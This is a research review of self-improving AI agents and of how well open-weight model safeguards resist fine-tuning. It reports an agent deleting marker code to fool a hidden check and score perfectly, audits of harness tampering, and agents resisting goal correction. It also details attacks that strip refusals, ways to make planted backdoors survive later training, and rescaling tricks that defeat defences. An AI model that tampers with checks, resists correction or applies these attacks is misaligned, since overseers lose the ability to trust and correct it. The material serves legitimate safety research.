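In another experiment, the researchers tried to use the DGM to fix a form of dishonesty. When its context grew long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and made up the result, such as reporting that all tests had passed when it had not run any. The harness added special markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, a checking function flagged the model for imitating a tool. The researchers hid this function from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

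The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2 on three tasks. One version reached 1.67 through real improvements, such as removing made-up tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem, because it deleted the code that added the markers the checking function was meant to detect. They found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the checking functions.

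The checking function failed because its input came from code that the agent could edit. The function never changed, just as the frozen layers kept their weights while the model around them stopped refusing. The agent also kept its goal but changed the information used to score its behavior, as the chess agent could by reprogramming the board, so even the theorem for realistic agents would not rule this out.

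Zhang and colleagues suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it. To catch a case like this one, that part would also have to record tool use itself rather than rely on logs from the code it checks.

### What later designers put out of reach

The DGM's successors let the system edit more of itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes modifications into a single editable program, so the system can also change how it improves itself. The language models and the evaluation procedure stay fixed, as does parent selection in the main experiments.

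Their results suggest why designers keep expanding the editable part. On a task of designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the system's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, but it reached only 0.213 when the researchers kept the original modifying agent fixed. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the full system reached 0.710, while the version with the fixed modifying agent stayed at the starting score of 0. That starting score was 0 only because the original agent gave its answers in the wrong format. The researchers have also run preliminary tests in which the system changes parent selection.

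*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a stricter boundary. A central program called the kernel runs each agent in a separate container, with no network access by default. The agent never receives the kernel's code, the hidden test data, the scoring programs or the passwords. If an edit changes even one byte of the kernel's files, the kernel rejects it before grading it. The kernel also holds back any edit that brings a suspiciously large gain, so that someone can review it. AIDE², another system from 2026, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

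| System | What it can edit | What the designers keep outside |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its instructions, tools and way of working | Language model, archive rules, parent selection, hidden checking functions |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for proposing modifications | Language models, evaluation procedure, parent selection in the main experiments |
| Infinity Machine | Its own harness | Kernel, scoring programs, hidden test data, passwords, spending limits |

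*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) generalizes this practice into a rule that a harness should never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. It recommends keeping test suites and logs in read-only storage outside the sandbox. The paper also reports that a few poisoned training tasks can lead an agent to write permanent rules into its harness that turn off security checks, such as verifying that a web connection is secure. The checks then stay off during later tasks that are not malicious.

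An independent audit suggests that damage of this kind is common inside the editable code. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to search published runs of several systems for edits that broke some basic requirement, for example by recording a score that did not match the real result. The model found at least one such edit in 63.1 percent of DGM rounds and 73.6 percent of Hyperagents rounds. Some edits from the first ten rounds remained at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds. The best final agents had an average of 3.5 such problems in the DGM and 5.2 in Hyperagents.

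The exact percentages are uncertain. In a test with planted examples, the auditor found 74.9 percent of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. In a round with ten such harmless edits, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 48 percent. Real rounds may produce fewer false alarms, because the researchers designed the harmless examples to resemble tampering. A flagged edit also may not involve cheating on the benchmark. In the DGM, 30 percent of the findings concerned code that records results. Still, early edits persisted, which suggests that choosing versions by score does little to remove these problems.

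The goal-preservation theorem applies to idealised agents that calculate the consequences of each rewrite and judge those consequences by their current goal. In these systems, by contrast, a language model proposes an edit, and a separate program decides what to do with the new version, mainly according to its score. A safety component in the editable code may survive if the model happens to leave it alone, or if removing it lowers the score. At present, designers can count on a component staying only if they put it outside the code the system can edit.

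### Preserving a mistake

An agent that protects its goal also protects any mistakes in it. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers specify the utility function wrongly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. Suppose the chess agent's designers want to change its goal to reward only games won without exploiting bugs. If the agent expects this change to reduce its average reward from 0.6 to 0.5 per step, as measured by its present utility function, the value of its future falls from 6 to 5. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, just as it had a reason to reject "always 1".

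Designing the agent to learn its goal over time doesn't necessarily help, because if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will prefer to modify itself to stop learning. Such an agent lacks what researchers call corrigibility, a willingness to let people modify it. Demski and colleagues treat this as a question of when an AI system would trust humans to make changes, but their theorems don't yet show how to build such a system in practice.

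Keeping a component outside the editable code can also preserve its mistakes, but people can still correct them. The operator of the Infinity Machine wrote two scoring programs that the agent could not edit but was able to exploit for a full round. The operator then fixed both programs, since only the agent was barred from editing them.

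## How long resistance lasts in independent tests

Researchers who train resistance into a model usually choose the attacks they test it against. Someone who downloads the model can use other data or software, try again when an attack fails, or train for longer. Since late 2024, several groups have tested these defences against attacks the developers did not plan for, and most of the protection was short-lived.

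### Repeating the original attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested RepNoise, which pushes a model's signals on harmful text towards noise, and TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. They attacked the inventors' released models only by fine-tuning, the one kind of tampering that both defences were meant to resist.

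RepNoise's original test code always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues' first change was to shuffle the examples, and they ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of these runs. But at the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat without the defence.

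TAR had the same weakness. Its inventors had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps failed completely and that a third raised the hazard score (accuracy on WMDP-Bio) to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the model without TAR. An attacker can keep the best run and discard the others. If a single run has a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent.

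RepNoise's resistance also depended on the training software. The original tests used a custom training program. With a widely used program from the company Hugging Face, the same attack made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one.

Changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training then made attacks on TAR much more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced the difference to the first few steps of an attack, when TAR's gradients are extremely large. They suspect the resulting updates damage the model, so the attack fails because training is unstable, not because the knowledge is gone. A learning rate schedule that keeps training stable removes most of this protection.

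Fine-tuning on unrelated data supports that explanation. After Qi and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely regained its knowledge of hazardous biology after training on text that TAR's developers had selected as safe to keep. Neither dataset contained the missing knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights. Filtered models, which never learned the subject, behaved differently in the Wikipedia test.

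Even without any tampering, the first released TAR model knew more than its test score suggested. It scored about 25 percent on WMDP-Bio, which is what guessing would give. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45 percent. A second release fixed this, but often gave nonsensical answers to questions as innocent as "What is microbiology?" It had also lost other abilities:

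| Test | Original model | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The inventors had measured general ability with MMLU, which shows one of the smaller losses. The last row shows that training the model to forget biology also weakened its ordinary refusals.

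Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging over attacks. The version of the TAR paper they examined reported a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. TAR's inventors had found that adapters defeated the defence, so an attacker would use one. But only two of the 28 attacks used adapters, so they barely affected the mean.

These findings narrowed the disagreement about TAR. According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 training steps. The abstract Tamirisa and colleagues later published refers to "hundreds of steps", and their corrected experiments also found that protection became unreliable by 1,000. They still conclude that progress on tamper resistance is achievable. Qi and colleagues do not rule this out, and accept that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases.

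### Sixteen steps

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology. Its fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. It also tried pruning and changes to the model's internal signals. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Hazard score before attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 10 | Unlearning score |
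|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 | 0 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score, measured before any attack, compares the loss of hazardous knowledge with the loss of general ability. A perfect method would score 1. TAR reduced the hazard score by 0.42, but it also reduced a weighted average of three general tests by 0.38. Dividing the difference, 0.04, by the largest useful reduction in the hazard score (0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45) gives TAR an unlearning score of 0.09.

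TAR was the only one of the eight methods that kept the hazard score below 50 percent, but its model often did not write fluently. Che and colleagues call its resistance "unremarkable" for that reason. A single training step on 64 examples raised the hazard score by more than 25 percentage points with six of the eight methods.

Casper and colleagues reviewed this and similar work and found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences last only several hundred steps in outside tests. Different units explain part of this gap, because a training step usually covers several examples. RepNoise's 10,000 examples would take 1,250 steps at eight examples per step, but only about 156 steps at 64. Units don't explain the gap for TAR, whose original claim was in steps and was not supported by independent tests.

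Developers of large open-weight models rarely publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before publishing the weights.

### Searching for the best attack

The TAMPERBENCH toolkit automates the search for a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 models with up to eight billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. The program tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack, a total of 7,560 trials. For each pairing, it kept the most harmful result that stayed within the 10 percent limit on lost capability.

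Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion weights, the worst case ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts used to get around refusals. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for adapters, so an attacker would lose little by using a standard method.

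Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. TAR had the clearest effect, lowering worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, not far above guessing, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, kept its general ability. It lowered harmfulness after fine-tuning done without harmful intent from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

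Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness after deliberate attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The defended models were all fairly small, but size alone seems to offer no protection. In a preliminary test with 64 harmful examples, an undefended Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 for harmfulness, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

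The defences did better against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the training data harmful, which is closer to the kind of attack Booster was designed to resist. They tuned the defence settings against this attack, then retuned the attack settings against the improved defence. TAR-V in the table is another group's implementation of TAR.

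| Model and defence | Harmfulness after weak attack, no defence | After weak attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B, Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR-V | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The first result is large enough to matter to a company that runs a fine-tuning service, and it held up when the attacker searched again. But the benefit varied a lot between models, and a full-strength adapter attack still brought every tuned defence to at least 0.82.

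These results concern refusals, not missing knowledge. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested models trained on filtered data, and the 10,000-step result for such models comes from the group that trained them. Some tampering needs no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning remain brittle when users manipulate prompts or internal signals instead.

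### Training for longer

An attacker may only need to keep running the same attack. Zloczower and colleagues tested this by applying six defences to four models and fine-tuning each defended model at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. Each run took 3,375 steps and went through 9,000 harmful examples three times. The researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each run, and attacked undefended copies in the same way for comparison.

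All 72 defended models were more harmful after the attack than before it. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. The smallest increase hardly matters in practice, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness also rose over about the same stretch of training as it did without a defence, so many of the defences did not delay the attack by much.

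| Defence and model, highest learning rate | Harmfulness, start → end | General ability, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |

Training on harmful data made the Vaccine model more capable as well as more harmful. CTRAP is meant to make a model useless when someone trains it on such data, but the CTRAP model kept most of its general ability.

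VAA, a defence that trains a model to keep refusing when its weights shift slightly, was the exception. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. The defended model's general ability started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. VAA did less well on Qwen3-8B. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363, where an attacker could have stopped training, and ended at 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255.

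Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and used one harmful dataset, so the result on Zephyr could depend on the particular run or dataset. They also note that VAA might fail on Zephyr under a longer attack. These limits matter less for the other defences, because a more varied attack could only have done better against them.

### Why some planted behaviour survives

Other research seems to show that behaviour trained into a model can be very hard to remove. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then put the models through safety training. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial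 training. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. These results raise the question of why refusals often do not survive training on ten examples.

More recent experiments suggest that backdoors are less durable than this makes them sound. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in each of three coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored model tried to send a file of passwords to an attacker. They then trained the models on ordinary programming tasks, first by imitation for 3,000 steps and then by reinforcement learning for 150.

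| Model size | Backdoor success when planted | After imitation training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Ordinary training removed most of the backdoor without anyone knowing it was there. It did not remove all of it, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. (Even a 7 percent success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly.)

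The dot product of two gradients, which SEAM uses to make harmful training damage a model's abilities, also helps explain why planted behaviours survive later training and why they erode. Let g_b be the gradient of the loss on the planted behaviour and g the gradient of the loss on the new task. Training on the new task doesn't affect the planted behaviour if the gradients are perpendicular, and weakens it if they point in partly opposite directions. Suppose g_b = (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary task with g = (−0.1, 1) raises the loss on the planted behaviour by 0.01 per step, while an attack that directly targets the behaviour, with g = (−1, 0), raises it by 0.1. Ordinary training can therefore do the same damage in ten times as many steps.

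Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived better when they were stronger at the start and when their gradients conflicted less with those of ordinary training. By strengthening the backdoor and reducing this conflict before release, they raised its success rate after imitation training from 20 to 74 percent in the model with seven billion weights. After reinforcement learning, the success rate was 76 percent. They didn't have the later developer's training data and knew only the kind of task and the software around the agent.

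The same approach might help a safeguard survive benign fine-tuning, since the calculation doesn't depend on whether the planted behaviour is harmful. It gives much less protection against a deliberate attacker, who can choose data whose gradient directly opposes the safeguard.

A backdoor is also harder to remove because its trigger is secret. Ordinary training data doesn't contain the trigger, so no example directly penalises the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write such examples. But anyone who wants to remove a model's refusals can easily think of requests that it refuses.

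A backdoor is usually easy to remove once someone trains the model against it. Huang and colleagues planted known backdoors in Qwen3-8B and then trained the model to behave normally when the trigger appeared. The harmful action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and occurred 1 or 2 percent of the time in the other three.

Adding a second, known backdoor and then training it away often removed an unknown one. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the originals. In some of the remaining cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then removed almost all the remaining originals. When the model contained up to four original backdoors, adding another erased only about 36 percent of them.

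Even a successful removal may leave something behind, as unlearning does. Huang and colleagues found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers of one model that behaved normally again.

Model fingerprints, which are distinctive properties that identify a model or its descendants, can last for a similar reason. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. These methods work only because fine-tuned models retain traces of the model they came from, which makes sense if ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly and nobody is trying to hide the connection.

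Developers can also plant a fingerprint, either as an unusual behaviour or as a faint pattern of noise in the weights. Planted behaviours probably erode much as backdoors and the user locks built into some models do. Surveys cited by Casper and colleagues report that making these marks more robust tends to make them easier to notice.

Evidence of which model an AI was derived from is easier to preserve than a safeguard. That evidence can remain readable in the weights even if the model's behaviour changes completely, whereas a safeguard such as refusal is useful only if it still determines the model's answers.

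### What would change each side's mind

The two sides disagree more about what to expect from better defences than about the existing results. Tamirisa and colleagues see evidence that resistance can improve, while Zloczower and colleagues say nobody should yet treat current defences as durable. A fair test would have to let outsiders design the attack after seeing both the weights and the defence.

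Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose measuring a model throughout the attack instead of only at the end. Every 100 steps, they multiply safety (one minus the hazard score) by capability, and they effectively average the results over 500 steps. This favors a model that stays safe for 400 steps over one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

Their results also show that a single number can mislead. TAR came last of eleven models despite an average safety of 0.917, because its capability was only 0.144. That safety score means it answered about 8 percent of the hazard questions correctly, far worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, scored best. Latent adversarial training, the best of the three defences, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an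 undefended, slightly newer Llama. With only 100 questions per test, that difference is too small to mean much.

A more useful measure would be how many more training steps an attack needs because of the defence. Independent testers would attack a defended model and its undefended original, using several datasets and random seeds and searching separately for the best attack settings for each model. They would record the step at which each model first became harmful while keeping, say, 90 percent of the undefended model's ability. If the undefended model took 50 steps and the defended one 5,000, the defence would have multiplied the number of steps by 100.

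A result like that, from a model still good at mathematics and conversation, should persuade most sceptics that training can produce lasting resistance. VAA on Zephyr is the most obvious candidate for a longer test, but it would first have to recover the general ability it lost, because it currently fails the capability condition before the attack begins.

Supporters of these defences should change their minds if the ratio stayed close to one even within the limits those supporters set. Testing this for TAR would require outsiders to search fully over attacks of no more than 500 steps. Testing it for Booster would require small amounts of harmful data from sources its developers had not used. Qi and colleagues compare such limited claims to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model could receive a similar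 rating for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but only if the testers were free to choose how to use those steps.

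## Whether resistance can be proved

A rating based on tests covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A proof could also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, so some researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee. Any such guarantee is limited, because someone who holds the weights can overwrite them all and train a new model from scratch. At most, a proof could show that a specified class of attacks needs a minimum number of training steps.

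Proving resistance requires the released weights to have some property that forces harmful training to be slow. Researchers have recently examined two such properties: how sharply the loss curves around the weights, and how little information the weights hold about harmful data.

### How curvature limits training speed

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, but the slope changes as the weights move. Curvature measures how quickly it changes. Where the curvature is high, a large step can overshoot the lowest point and leave the loss higher than before.

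For a single weight x with the loss ½λx², the curvature is λ and the slope is λx. A step of size η therefore moves x to (1 − ηλ)x. If η is larger than 2/λ, each step ends farther from the minimum than it started.

A model with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. Plain gradient descent uses one step size for all of them, so the direction with the highest curvature limits how large that step size can be. If the highest curvature is 2, a step size of 0.5 is safe, and one step halves the error in a direction with curvature 1. If the highest curvature is 100, a safe step size is 0.01, and halving the same error takes 69 steps.

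Two versions of a model can compute the same function but have very different loss curvatures. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v, and the right answer for an input of 1 is also 1. The loss is then ½(uv − 1)². When the error is zero, the highest curvature is u² + v². At (1, 1) this is 2, so the largest stable step, which is 2 divided by the curvature, is 1. At (10, 0.1) the model computes the same function because the product is still 1, but the curvature is about 100 and the largest stable step is about 0.02.

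Anyone who can edit the weights can undo this by dividing u by 10 and multiplying v by 10.

### SpecDef

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, turned this effect into a defence called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. (Rosati was also the lead author of RepNoise.) They begin by linking curvature to the model's weight matrices. A matrix's singular values describe how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and the largest one, σ₁, is the most it can stretch any vector. In common network designs, the highest curvature is at least

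σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

where B is one of the weight matrices, A and C depend on the rest of the network, and the two angles measure how poorly the main directions of the matrices line up. A developer can therefore raise the curvature by raising σ₁(B), unless those directions are nearly perpendicular.

SpecDef does this once, before release:

1. Choose a few layers and write each weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ holds the singular values.
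2. Multiply the largest singular values by a factor α. This turns Σ into Σ̃ and W into UΣ̃Vᵀ.
3. Insert a new layer, UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after the altered one. The product of the two is the original W.

For example, suppose a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and the other by 1. With α = 1,000, it stretches the first by 3,000, and the new layer shrinks that direction by a factor of 1,000, back to 3. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. In tests on a Llama model, scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point, even with α at one billion.

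The guarantee comes from standard results about gradient descent. For Nesterov's method, which has the best possible rate for a method that uses only gradients, the number of steps needed to bring a bowl-shaped loss within ε of its minimum is about

√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε).

L is the highest curvature, and ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the released weights to the minimum. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100. SpecDef is meant to go further and make the largest stable step so small that the updates have no effect. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below one millionth, so Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with α at about one million.

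This does not guarantee that harmful training will be slow, because the formula describes the hardest problem with a given curvature, and a particular attack may be much easier. In the example with u and v, the high curvature at (10, 0.1) lies in the direction that corrects the error, so one suitably small step corrects a small error about as well as a larger step at (1, 1). High curvature slows training only when other weights need a larger step.

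A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers at their lowest learning rate, the average run took 293 steps without SpecDef and 33 with SpecDef at α = 1,000. The average final harmfulness score was slightly higher with SpecDef (0.67 compared with 0.62), although at least one of the three runs damaged the model.

With larger multipliers, SpecDef did much better than the ten earlier defences in the comparison. The table shows how many fine-tuning steps it took to reach 60 percent on WMDP-Bio with some of these defences.

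| Defence | Lowest learning rate | Second-highest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | not within 510 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not within 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not within 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data (*Deep Ignorance*) | – | not within 510 | 126 |
| SpecDef, α = 10,000 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |

Several of the older defences looked strong at the lowest learning rate but failed within 70 steps at a higher one. The filtered model lasted longest, but the comparison is rough because it is a different model from the others. With SpecDef, the model's ability to predict ordinary text collapsed within about ten steps at every learning rate, and its score stayed below 20 percent. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defender because the attacker ends up with a useless model.

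Protecting refusals took a larger multiplier. With α = 10,000, average harmfulness still reached 0.62 at the lowest learning rate, while with α = 1,000,000 every run collapsed. The researchers also tried three optimisers that account for the shape of the loss. Muon, the most successful, still failed once α reached 100,000.

But SpecDef stops harmless training too, because the change in curvature does not depend on what the training data contains. If the developer wants to turn a chat model into a school tutor, SpecDef would preserve the model's refusals only by also preventing the tutoring data from changing the model. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and in a July 2026 follow-up the same group aims to control curvature for particular kinds of data.

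### What a knowledgeable attacker can restore

The inserted layer is also easy to remove, because someone who recognises it can multiply it with its neighbour to recover the original matrix. Rosati and colleagues did not try to hide the layer, because they have a more general result that would apply even to a well-hidden change.

Suppose a network has n layers, and the largest singular value among its weight matrices is M. The paper's limit theorem states that adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers can reduce this value to M^(1/k) without changing the model's outputs. For example, if M is one million and k is 3, a matrix that stretches a vector by a factor of a million can be replaced by three matrices that each stretch it by a factor of 100.

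The size of the attacker's model grows in proportion to k, but the defender has to square the multiplier M to make the attacker double k. Raising M from a million to a trillion, for instance, only raises k from 3 to 6, so a defender can't get far ahead by choosing an enormous multiplier.

The experiments support this. When SpecDef altered a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding one layer was enough to defeat α = 100,000, and adding three was enough for α = 1 billion. The hazard score then passed 60 percent within 130 steps. Rosati and colleagues also altered every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a much smaller model. Restoring normal training made that model about 4 times larger for α = 100,000, 6 times for one million and 10 times for ten million. They report that each training step went from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Without SpecDef, ten steps were enough to remove this model's safeguard, so an attack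 would still need little compute even if each step took ten times as much.

It is less clear which other defences the theorem covers. A companion theorem shows that, if the inputs and the slopes of the activation functions are bounded, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while preserving the outputs. Together, the theorems cover SpecDef and any similar defence that preserves the outputs and slows training by raising the highest curvature.

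In the paper's main text, Rosati and colleagues go further and state that the attack works against any open-weight defence that maximises training time on unsafe goals. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they measured the singular values of several trained defences, including RepNoise, TAR and RMU, and found them close to those of the undefended model. These defences do not raise curvature in the way the theorem assumes, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that the theory "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

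The evidence against the older defences is experimental. They seem to make the loss unusually flat in the directions that harmful training must follow, which slows an attack at a low learning rate. A mild rescaling that makes the loss steeper removed most of this protection. An attack on RepNoise had not reached 60 percent on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, but with rescaling it reached that score in 26. For RMU, the number of steps fell from more than 510 to 23. TAR resisted better, with an average score of 51 percent and at least one collapsed run.

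The theorem doesn't cover filters that run on another machine, which don't depend on training being slow. It also doesn't cover attackers who train a new model on the protected model's answers, because Rosati and colleagues exclude them from the start.

### Zero information, one step

Filtering does not guarantee that an attack will take a long time, even if it leaves the weights with no information about the harmful data and the attacker should therefore have to supply all of it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

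Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. It is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Suppose a developer draws a harmful dataset D and a safe dataset independently, then trains only on the safe one. The final weights Θ don't depend on which harmful examples the developer drew, so I(D; Θ) = 0.

Mutual information has nothing to do with curvature. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the earlier example neither adds nor removes any information, so a guarantee calculated from mutual information alone would promise the same number of steps for both versions. To be true, it would have to hold for whichever version trains fastest. This still leaves room for a useful guarantee if even the fastest version is slow, so Rosati and colleagues construct a model that has no information and recovers immediately:

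1. The input X is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the right answer Y is the same as X.
2. The model's output is aX, and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is always 0, which reveals nothing about Y. The developer also never used any harmful data to set a.
3. For every example, the loss ½(aX − Y)² equals ½(a − 1)². At a = 0 its slope is −1.
4. One step with a learning rate of 1 moves a to 1, where the loss is zero.

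A guarantee that depends only on mutual information has to cover this model, so it can never promise more than one step.

A small variation shows how limited the measure is. Suppose the output is abX. A model released with a = 0 and b = 1 again recovers in one step. If a and b are both 0, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes either parameter. Yet the two models give the same outputs, and neither contains any information.

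Conversely, a model can keep all the information but barely reveal it. For example, a one-weight model could start at 0 and train with a learning rate of 0.5 on one harmful example, whose answer Y is +1 or −1, and three harmless ones, whose answer is 0. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at 0.5Y. If it comes first, the later examples shrink the weight to 0.0625Y. The sign of the weight shows Y in both cases, but retraining until the loss is below 0.01 takes two steps in the first case and three in the second.

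The one-step model is an extreme case because its input already contains the answer, but a filtered language model is in a milder version of the same position. It has learned general biology and can follow a technical argument, so it may need to learn only a little more to do the harmful task. Experiments would have to measure how much. The proof rules out a guarantee based on information alone, but Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks.

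They also tested how much the scale of the weights matters in real networks. In one experiment, they attached a small classifier to Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, and set it up to start with no information about the right answers. They then shrank some of the classifier's frozen weights by different amounts, which left its outputs unchanged. At the original scale, the classifier typically reached 70 percent accuracy after one step. At one-fiftieth of that scale, it took 306 steps. An attacker could cancel this delay exactly by raising the learning rate, so a slow attack at a fixed learning rate is weak evidence of resistance.

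In another experiment, researchers made BERT-Tiny, a very small model, unlearn two categories of news. The model needed 280 training steps to relearn them, but only 25 after a rescaling that preserved its outputs. This comparison comes from a single run. Both versions did best at the highest of the three learning rates tested, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

### Rescaling a filtered model

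The most disputed test uses two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, one unfiltered and one filtered. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the attention weights without changing any output, which takes one pass over those weights and no training or data. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio and held out 100 others for testing. Each run lasted 293 steps. The table gives averages of three runs, except in the last column, which gives medians.

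| Model | Correct on training questions | Correct on held-out questions | Steps to first reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to train quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. Rescaling in the other direction made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the ordinary filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of how the weights happen to represent the model, and that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect".

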